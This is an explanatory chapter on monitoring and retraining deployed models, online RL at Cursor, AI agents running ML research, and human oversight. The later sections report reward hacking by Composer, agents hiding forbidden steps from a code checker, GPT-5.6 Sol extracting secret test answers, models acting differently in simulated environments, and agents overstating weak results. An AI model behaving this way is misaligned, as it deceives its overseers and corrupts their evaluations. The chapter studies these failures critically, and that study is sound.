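A model that passes every release test can still get worse in use, because its weights stay the same while customers, products and prices change. Practitioners keep monitoring the system after launch, and in some industries the law requires them to. They check the model's inputs and outputs, investigate alerts, collect labels for recent cases, retrain the model and fix whatever breaks.

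### Too many alerts

Six of the 18 engineers who spoke to Shankar and colleagues described an on-call system in which one engineer looks after a model for a week or two, opens a ticket for every bug or complaint, and reports the major problems at the end of the shift. Four engineers worked to an agreed minimum standard, such as 95% accuracy for an image classifier, which avoids arguments about whether a model is broken.

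Most daily checks are automatic. They count missing values and test whether values fall within sensible limits and whether the data has the expected columns. One engineer gave the example of a dataset that should cover 50 states but has only 40. Checks like these need no labels, so they can catch a fault on the day it starts.

Deciding when an unusual value should trigger an alert is much harder. An engineer at a cloud-computing company said that nobody knows how to set the thresholds, and they are hard to interpret once the colleague who chose them has left. If a team checks 200 features a day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the team gets two false alarms a day on average. If a real problem turns up every two months, the engineer on duty has to pick it out of about 120 alerts.

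An engineer working on recommender systems estimated that 90% of his alerts needed no immediate action. When there are too many alerts, people start to silence them and can miss a real drop in performance. At one advertising company, new engineers panicked during their first two shifts, so they now accompany a colleague until they know the patterns. The company was also working on a model that would filter alerts by how often engineers had acted on each type before. This would reduce unnecessary alerts, but it could also hide the first serious case of a type that had always been harmless.

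### Changed inputs and changed answers

An alert about the inputs doesn't necessarily mean the model is making more mistakes. Suppose customers of the email company start writing in Spanish. The inputs have changed, but a refund request still belongs in the billing folder. If the company then sets up a separate refund team, customers may send the same emails as before, but refund requests now belong in a different folder. Researchers call this second kind of change *concept drift*.

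| What happens | What the input checks show | What new labels show | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers start writing in Spanish | A jump on the first day | More errors, if the model can't handle Spanish | Label Spanish emails and retrain |
| Refunds move to a new team | Nothing | More errors | Relabel old refund requests and retrain |
| Software stops recording customers' plans | A jump on the first day | More errors, if the model relies on the plan | Fix the software |

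An engineer updating the model for the new refund team could easily make the mistake of simply retraining it on last year's emails, which would teach it to use the old folder again.

A model's inputs can change without much harm to its predictions. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) found that 190 of the 428 features in a fraud dataset of 590,000 transactions differed significantly between the earlier and later halves, yet the change didn't consistently make predictions worse. With that many transactions, a statistical test can detect differences far too small to matter, so a team that raised an alert for every significant change would get 190 alerts, possibly none of which would require a fix.

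### Rules on top of the model

Retraining is slow, so engineers often repair a fault by adding a rule. At a small language-processing company, a model kept misidentifying the Egyptian president because people spell his name in many ways. Retraining would have meant relabelling all the training data, so an engineer added a rule that looks for names with similar spelling. An engineer responsible for a customer-service chatbot told Shankar and colleagues that it might invent opening hours, so a filter blocks any suggested reply that contains a time.

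Rules like these keep a product working, but they pile up. The engineer on recommender systems said it was too risky to remove old filters even after the model had improved, because something else might depend on them. An old rule can also become a fault. If the company later connects the chatbot to its appointment calendar, the chatbot's filter will block correct replies about when a technician is coming. The team could record why it added each rule, then periodically run the system in shadow mode without that rule to see which replies change.

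Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, has automated part of this upkeep. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao describes a program that reviews code and turns developers' reactions into candidate rules. It tests the candidates on new code, activates those with enough support, and can disable a rule that keeps getting negative reactions. Developers can also edit or delete the rules, which they can't do with a model's weights. Over 110,000 code repositories had turned the feature on and had produced about 44,000 rules, an average of less than one each, so it's too early to know whether the feature prevents the pile-up that the interviewed engineers described. The share of reported bugs that developers fixed had risen from 52% to nearly 80%, but Zhao attributes that to earlier offline experiments.

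### Two weeks without labels

Six engineers told Shankar and colleagues that correct answers for live predictions arrived late. One in finance said the delay was always at least two weeks, and some answers never came.

Suppose a bank's fraud model scores 100,000 card payments a day, and the bank retrains it every night. The bank learns which payments were fraudulent 14 days later, when customers dispute them. On 1 March, a software change starts marking every foreign payment as domestic. The first labels for that day's payments arrive on 15 March. By then the model has scored

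14 days × 100,000 payments = 1.4 million payments

and the bank has trained 14 new versions. All of them may carry the fault. They learned from payments made before 1 March, when the country was still correct, so they still rely on it. After 15 March, the faulty records enter the training data and the model starts to learn that the country doesn't matter. If someone then fixes the software, the model will ignore information that has become useful again.

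A smaller fault takes even longer to find. If 200 payments a day are fraudulent and the model normally catches 160, a drop to 100 would be obvious from one day's labels, but a drop to 154 could easily be chance. The bank would need about eight days of labels to be reasonably sure the model had got worse, and the model would have scored 2.2 million payments by then.

An engineer at a cybersecurity company said that with daily retraining, you don't need to worry about the model going stale. This works if labels arrive quickly. The bank's labels arrive late, so a model trained last night is already two weeks out of date.

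Some teams pay people to label recent cases. One marketing company hired freelancers to label about 20 examples a day, while another company spent two to three years building a process for labelling live data by hand. Twenty examples a day are enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but may not reveal a small one. A model with 95% accuracy would make about 7 errors on a week's 140 examples. It would make about 28 if its accuracy fell to 80%, but about 10 if it fell to 93%, and an increase from 7 to 10 could be due to chance.

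Teams can also look for warning signs that are easier to obtain. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) lists worsening scores, disagreement with a model running in shadow mode, and shifts in the inputs. If the bank tracked the share of foreign payments, it would see that share fall to zero on 1 March without having to wait for any disputes.

But many faults are new to the team. The engineers described one system with a corrupted default value for missing data and another in which half the entries in one field were missing for a long time. Without labels, they looked for such bugs by comparing groups of customers and reading individual examples. One engineer recalled that a colleague happened to notice two swapped variables while reviewing the training code. Training accuracy had been high, so he doubted that any test would have found the mistake.

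### When a model shapes its own training data

Late labels eventually arrive, but when the bank's model blocks a payment, the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent. Suppose the model wrongly blocks every payment to a new online shop. Because no payments go through, the next version's training data contains nothing to correct the mistake. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a deployed model affects the data that trains its successor.

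Predictions can also change the outcome they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative*. In its simplified example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default, so it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The next model learns from records in which such borrowers default more often.

This example is adapted from a coin-flipping example in the same paper. Suppose risky borrowers default 60% of the time at the standard interest rate. For every 10 points the predicted default rate is above 50%, the bank raises their interest rate enough to add 3 points to the actual default rate. The bank retrains the model after each round of loans.

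| Version | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| No model (standard interest for everyone) | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| First | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| Second | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| Third | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| After many rounds | 64.3% | 64.3% |

The last version is *performatively stable*, which means retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. Its prediction for the group is exactly right, so ordinary monitoring would find nothing wrong, even though 4.3 of those 64.3 points come from the bank's own interest rates.

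A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest error either. Suppose there are as many safe borrowers as risky ones, and the safe borrowers default 40% of the time at the standard rate and pay less interest when the bank predicts a lower risk. The bank minimizes its squared error by predicting 75% for the risky group and 25% for the safe one. The actual default rates then become 67.5% and 32.5%. These predictions are further from the actual rates than the stable model's, but the outcomes are easier to predict because the two groups now differ more. The bank lowers its error partly by pushing more of its risky customers into default, so minimizing error is a poor goal for a model that affects people's lives.

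Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data and the loss meets certain mathematical conditions. When these conditions fail, retraining may never settle. In the lending example, if every 10 points of predicted risk added 12 points of actual risk, predictions would climb until every risky borrower defaulted. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes a method that slows the pace of retraining and prevents large changes between versions.

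The bank can measure the effect directly by offering a small random group of borrowers the standard interest rate, whatever the model predicts. If those borrowers default less often than similar borrowers who pay more, the difference shows how much risk the bank is creating. This costs some money, but the bank couldn't measure the effect by collecting more of its ordinary data, however often it retrained the model.

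### Training on what users do

Some companies avoid long waits for labels by learning from users' reactions within hours. Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 points if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If p is the chance that she accepts, the average reward for making the suggestion is

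0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of success earns 0.15 points on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Training therefore teaches the model to make no suggestion when the chance of success is below 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

The method needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can calculate the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions. That is probably an improvement for users, although Jain doesn't report whether they finished their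 work faster.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor uses it to update Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. Each cycle starts with billions of *tokens* (the small pieces of text that a language model processes) from users' work with the current version. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the new version for serious regressions. If the results are good, it releases that version. The cycle takes about five hours.

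In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest and Cursor gives no margins of error, but they come from real users, whom developers find hard to simulate. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that models sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently in it.

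Training on live data also produced two reward exploits. In one, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so these examples carried no penalty. For example, if success on a hard task earns 1 point and failure earns −1, a model with a 20% chance of success averages −0.6 points by trying and gets 0 by making an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

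The other exploit was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Engineers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward. Both exploits were feedback loops, because the model's behaviour determined which of its failures reached the training data.

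Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because users are trying to get work done and will react badly. This is true when users notice the cheating and the reward measures it. In both exploits, however, the reward did not capture the problem, and people had to correct it. Users may even reward a fault, as when they liked the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, which is too soon to learn that an edit contains a security flaw. If someone found the flaw after 90 days, Cursor could already have released over 400 newer versions.

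### Teaching without meaning to

A five-hour cycle is fast for a language model, but it still differs from interactive machine learning. When the head of support drags an email into the billing folder, she means to teach the model, she sees what changes, and she can undo it. A programmer who rejects a suggestion is trying to write code. The update combines her reaction with millions of others and changes all the weights, so she can't tell whether anything she did made the next version better. By the 2014 definition, the five-hour cycle is closer to the slow, asynchronous workflow, even though practitioners no longer relay each message themselves.

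A user may not know that she is helping to train a model. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* explains that with Privacy Mode off, the company may train its models on users' prompts, code and editor actions. With Privacy Mode on, it doesn't. A user who reads the policy can choose whether to contribute, but she can't control how her actions are interpreted. She might reject a correct suggestion because she wants to write the line herself, and the model would be penalized as if the suggestion were wrong. Companies with confidential code also have more reason to turn Privacy Mode on, so the model may learn less about the kind of code they write.

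Unconscious teaching spares users tiresome questions, and they are unlikely to change their behaviour to suit the training. With enough users, random misunderstandings partly cancel out, but those that most users share do not, so it helps to ask a small sample of users why they accepted or rejected something.

### How often to retrain

Shankar and colleagues interviewed engineers whose companies retrained models anywhere from every hour to every few months. None of the engineers reported a scientific method for choosing the interval. One engineer in financial technology called the choice "finger to the wind". Another said retraining took three to four hours, so his company started the next run as soon as the last one finished.

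*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) bases the choice on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the model's expected future performance. If performance falls at a steady rate, a simple formula can combine them:

cost per day = C ÷ T + a × (L + T ÷ 2)

C is the cost of one retraining, T is the number of days between retrainings, and L is the delay before labels arrive. The value of a is how much the daily cost of mistakes rises with each day that the model's information ages. On average, that information is L + T ÷ 2 days old. The cost is lowest when

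T = √(2C ÷ a)

Suppose retraining costs $1,000, including people's time for checking the new version. Each day the model ages adds ten mistakes a day at $2 each, so a is $20. The best interval is √(2,000 ÷ 20) = 10 days. With a label delay of 14 days, the company pays $100 a day for retraining, $100 for ageing between retrainings and $280 for the delay, a total of $480. Retraining daily would raise the total to $1,290. Keeping the 10-day interval but getting labels in seven days would lower it to $340, whereas changing only the retraining schedule could not bring it below $480.

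In practice, performance rarely falls so steadily, so some teams retrain when errors rise rather than on fixed dates. Dasari compared these approaches in 3,933 runs on simulated data, network-intrusion records and loan records. Each model could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. One group of models retrained on a fixed schedule, another when recent errors passed a threshold, and a third when a statistical test detected a change in the error rate.

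For models that stayed frozen between retrainings, retraining on a fixed schedule worked best after sudden or gradual changes. On the simulated data, it gave accuracy about 9 to 16 points higher after the change than the other approaches did. The threshold used up most of its retrainings on random noise before the data changed, and the statistical test missed gradual changes. Retraining in response to errors worked better only when the data kept switching between two patterns. For models that also learned from every new example, the choice of approach made no practical difference.

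These results support a fixed schedule as a starting point, but they don't show that alarms are useless. In the experiment, labels arrived immediately and all the models were simple and linear. The strict limit on retraining also made false alarms especially harmful. A company able to do an extra retraining run could use a fixed schedule and also retrain after a confirmed change.

The retraining interval also has to be longer than the time needed to train and release a version. In some runs, Dasari scheduled retraining every 500 steps although each update took 520. Each update was still in progress when the next was due, so the model missed about half its planned retrainings. People also need time to check each version. A team that can review one version a week shouldn't release one every five hours unless it trusts its automatic tests to catch serious faults.

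### When to stop automatic updates

A team should pause automatic retraining if the input checks find corrupted data or new labels stop arriving, because it may otherwise train the fault into the next model. It should also pause if the model's behaviour changes in a way nobody can explain, even if the reward is rising. For Composer, a sharp fall in edits would be a good reason to pause.

The team needs to compare each new version with an old reference version as well as with the previous one. If edits fell by 1% with every release, no single drop would look alarming. But a team that released a new version every five hours would make 67 releases in two weeks, and edits would fall by about half.

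Pausing updates doesn't remove the faulty model, so the team also needs a working version to return to. It should keep old versions for longer than the label delay. The bank, for example, discovers its fault on 15 March and needs a model from February. Even that model would misread foreign payments until someone repaired the software. The bank should therefore fix the country field first, correct or exclude the records since 1 March, and have an engineer check the next version before nightly retraining starts again.

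## Letting AI agents run the experiments

Nightly retraining runs the same training code on newer data. An AI *agent*, a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the results, can also change the code. Suppose the engineer gives an agent the training code for the email model, which files 80% of held-out emails correctly. The agent adds a feature that counts two-word phrases, trains the model, reads a score of 82% and keeps the change. Then it doubles the learning rate and the score falls to 79%, so it restores the old value and tries another change, and it can continue this way all night.

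Grid search and AutoML run a similar loop, but they choose among options that a person listed. An agent can write code for an option nobody thought of, such as a feature that detects when a customer mentions a competitor.

### How AIDE searches

*AIDE* (2025) presents a system of that name, which treats machine-learning work as a search through a tree of programs. Each round has four steps:

1. A language model writes a new program, starting from an earlier one and a summary of all the attempts so far.
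2. The system runs the program and measures its score.
3. It adds the program and its score to the tree, with a link to the earlier program.
4. A search rule picks the program to work on next.

After a set number of rounds, AIDE returns the program with the highest score. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) explains that the language model can draft a program from scratch, debug one that crashed or improve one that works. Each run in that study produced 30 programs. A short run on the email project might look like this, with invented scores:

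| Round | Step | Starts from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft a word-count model | Nothing | 80% |
| 2 | Draft a decision tree | Nothing | Crashed |
| 3 | Debug the decision tree | Round 2 | 78% |
| 4 | Add previous complaints as a feature | Round 1 | 84% |
| 5 | Raise the learning rate | Round 4 | 82% |
| 6 | Count two-word phrases | Round 4 | 86% |

The tree lets the system return to round 4 after the bad result in round 5. But a search that always builds on the best program can miss interactions between changes, unless the language model happens to propose those changes together. An engineer who changes one thing at a time can miss them too.

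According to *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), AIDE achieved the best results of its time on MLE-Bench, a benchmark of Kaggle competitions, particularly with OpenAI's o1-preview model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues list several other systems with a similar loop. AlphaEvolve uses a language model's proposals in an evolutionary search over algorithms, and Autoresearch repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model. All these systems need a score that a program can calculate.

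### What people still choose

A person can change the score AIDE optimizes without changing how it searches. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) replaces AIDE's usual score with a competition score or a ranking against human competitors, without changing the core of the program.

A study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley shows how many such choices people make before an agent starts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models.

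| Choice | What the researchers decided |
|---|---|
| Goal | Reduce one kind of bad behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief |
| Score | Combined improvement on three to five benchmarks |
| Budget | About 30 minutes of training on one GPU per method, and up to 48 hours per agent |
| Permitted actions | Almost any training method, but no benchmark data and no training examples from the agent or a larger model |
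| Acceptance | No clear loss of general ability, plus tests that the agents never saw |

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If training raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1, the method closes 0.5 of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the *geometric mean* of the shares closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 0.9, 0.6 and 0 of the gap has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't score well by neglecting one benchmark.

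Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and a shared leaderboard, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another copy of the model checked the code, and then the agent trained the small model and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agent then posted the score and the code for the others to build on.

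For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so the researchers' choice of several different tests was important to the success.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and on every one the best agent method beat the best human idea, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, which is unsurprising because a single benchmark without improvement makes the whole score zero. The contest was unequal because the agents could see a score and try again, while the people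 submitted each idea once. The winning agent method was also the best of about 150, so its score includes some selection bias. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

A second test is more informative about how to divide work between people and agents. The researchers started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found that the human ideas didn't help. Both groups of agents had read the same human research, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are worthless. But suggesting a first experiment may not be a good use of an expert's time when the agent can test dozens.

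### Raising the score without improving the model

An agent that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep changes that raise the score without improving the model. Suppose the email agent finds a backup folder containing the held-out emails with their correct labels and adds them to the training data. The score rises from 86% to 99%, but the model files next week's emails no better than before.

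Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Most of the cheating involved resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, building training data to imitate the benchmark, or hiding a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, from the program that checked the code.

Even a 2.4% rate matters when a search picks the best of many attempts. If each of 150 methods had a 2.4% chance of containing a trick, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did, and the search would select that method if the trick raised its score enough. Since the agents could extend one another's code, an undetected trick could also spread. The researchers kept the held-out data where the agents couldn't open it and rejected code that didn't match its written description. These precautions make cheating harder, though the checker was the same model as the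 agents and might have missed some of the same things.

Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how capable an agent is. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this in June when it tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

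METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

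METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Counting the attempts as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for working out answers that it only found. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for the estimate. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

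An engineer has the same difficulty when an agent reports a large improvement. She can reject a run that cheated, but she can't learn from its score how good an honest attempt would have been. To find out, she has to close the loophole and run the experiment again.

### When there is no score

Many research questions don't come with a score. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two such questions, taken from unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the people who wrote those papers graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

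For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate GPU credits and web access. It did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the original researchers had taken, but their judgement was poor after that. They used small datasets they had made up or picked by hand to reject promising hypotheses, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent.

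The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, but over dozens of rounds these reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats to the paper when they needed to design a better experiment. The agents also ignored explicit instructions, including limits on the paper's length.

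Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, produced nearly all of the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

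The contrast with Chen and colleagues' study makes sense, because their agents could see within an hour or so whether a method had worked, and they lost little when one failed. An agent has no comparable score to show that its dataset is too small to settle a question. On tasks that do have a score, agents have improved quickly. Tom's Hardware describes an Anthropic test in which models try to make training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about three times with a May 2025 model to about 52 times with an April 2026 model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

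Anthropic has also tried to measure its models' research judgement. The models proposed a better next step than the researcher in 64% of 129 cases, but the company had chosen cases where the researcher's decision left room for improvement. A fair comparison would also include cases where the researcher had chosen well.

### How much of the work agents do

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on agents in their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's levels, which run from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "collaborates" level, Claude can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from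 a general instruction while a person supervises.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of it, and it wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

Claude also rated the tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A generous rater could inflate the 26%, though that probably wouldn't explain the whole rise from under 1%. It would help if people rated a few hundred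 of the same tasks, chosen at random, without seeing Claude's ratings.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses different measures, including how long agents run. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent that spends six hours on a useless idea adds as much to this total as one that spends six hours solving a problem. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

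Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the figure leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI says people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In its records, high-level planning accounts for very little of the text agents produce. This is consistent with people setting the direction, but it is weak evidence because even an important plan can be short.

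Neither company's figures show how much faster its models are improving. METR investigated this at Anthropic from August to October, with access to internal data and staff, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that number very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement.

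In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, but even an accurate estimate wouldn't imply that the company moves 12 times as fast. *Amdahl's law* gives the overall gain when only part of a process speeds up:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that was sped up, and s is how many times as fast that part now runs. If agents do half the work 12 times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole process is only 1.85 times as fast. Even instant agents would only double its speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the new constraint at Anthropic.

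Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that this makes the work harder to verify but argues that the details could help other companies go faster. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. That conclusion agrees with Kirgis and colleagues' results and is based on newer models.

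### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows software developers at one company before and after a "2x mandate". The researchers counted *pull requests*, proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. AI came to write about 90% of them.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 3.1 times as many |
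| Number of people reviewing | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% to 68% |
| Share with an AI review | About 19% to 84% |

Suppose the company began with 100 pull requests a week, of which people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. By the end, it would have 310 a week, of which people would review about 211 and leave 99 unreviewed. People would be reviewing more than twice as many pull requests, but the number that no colleague had read would have grown ninefold.

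AI-written changes were also larger, and after the mandate they took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. The company kept up mainly by bypassing human reviewers, and late in the study it began to let software approve some changes automatically.

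This is good evidence that output can grow faster than human review. It doesn't show that the unreviewed code was worse, or whether people would catch a bad machine-learning experiment. A reviewer can often understand an ordinary software change by reading it and running some tests. But if an agent changes the email model's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.03, reading the change tells her almost nothing about its effect. To judge the result, she needs to know how many random seeds the agent tried, what it discarded and whether any test emails got into the training data. So review could limit model development more than the software figures suggest, or less if a single well-designed test can settle the value of a hundred small changes.

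*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI research code from 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests a few very active people account for much of it.

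The rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many agents at once. But in early 2024, before agents were in use, the group's rate was only about 50%, so colleagues already checked less of their work. Companies also keep much of their most important training code private, so these methods can't be applied to it.

Even a recorded review may not be an independent check. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, a site for sharing code, received no review. When people did take part, they often gave the agent further instructions. A comment such as "now make the tests pass" counts as review activity, even if the person hasn't judged whether the change was a good idea.

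### Does the practitioner gain or lose?

There are good reasons to welcome the new division of work. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The email engineer could stop adjusting learning rates and spend the week with the head of support, working out which cancellations the tests don't cover. She would contribute knowledge that the agent lacks while it did the repetitive searching. The 30 runs in which human ideas brought no improvement support this division, at least for problems with good tests.

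However, she also learned things by doing the tedious part. After fifty experiments of her own, she knows that a new random seed can move the score by a point, and that staff once filed 300 emails in the wrong folder. If an agent reports 99%, she suspects a data leak, while someone who has only read the agents' summaries might accept the score.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this worry about research on making AI systems safe. It argues that some of this research is so hard to supervise that convincing results could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens. Its argument applies less to Chen and colleagues' experiments, because hidden tests could expose a method that didn't work.

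Kirgis and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that detailed knowledge helps. They chose graders who had spent months on the same questions, because such people can judge the work more thoroughly than an ordinary reviewer with only a few hours. But the AI reviewers found many of the same faults, and the study didn't include less experienced human reviewers for comparison.

OpenAI's account contains a possible early sign that colleagues are losing contact with each other. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, one stopped holding them, and people posted fewer questions in a main help channel. OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents are good at troubleshooting, which is probably right. But the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed got many of their ideas for experiments by talking to colleagues, and researchers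 who get their answers from an agent no longer have those conversations when they need help.

None of these studies tested whether practitioners who hand over their experiments to agents become worse at judging them. Researchers could test this directly by having some engineers run their own experiments for six months while others supervise agents, then giving both groups the same reports with hidden errors. The supervisors might do worse because they were less familiar with the details, or better because they had seen ten times as many results.

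Until someone runs that test, teams can watch for the problem themselves. Before opening an agent's results, an engineer could write down how she expects each change to affect the score. She could also repeat a random 5% of the accepted experiments by hand. If her predictions get steadily worse, or she can't explain why a repeated experiment worked, she should take back some of the work from the agent before approving much more.

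## Placing human oversight in the cycle

*Oversight* is people's ability to see what a system or its developers are doing, judge it, and change or stop it. At each step, before the next change arrives, people have to see the current one, know enough to judge it, and have the authority to stop it. For example, an engineer can take work back from an agent only if she notices a problem while there is still time to act.

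The people who can see a change, judge its effects and stop a release are often different people. Suppose an agent at the email company changes the training code every night and releases a new version each morning. The engineer can see the change in the log, the head of support can tell whether the new replies are acceptable, and only the product manager may stop a release. If the three meet on Fridays, they will mostly discuss versions that customers no longer use.

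The table shows one way to assign the decisions, assuming that the model can also use tools such as the refund system.

| Step | Decision | Evidence needed | Person responsible | Latest useful moment to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Which errors matter most | Examples of errors and what they cost customers | Head of support | Before training starts |
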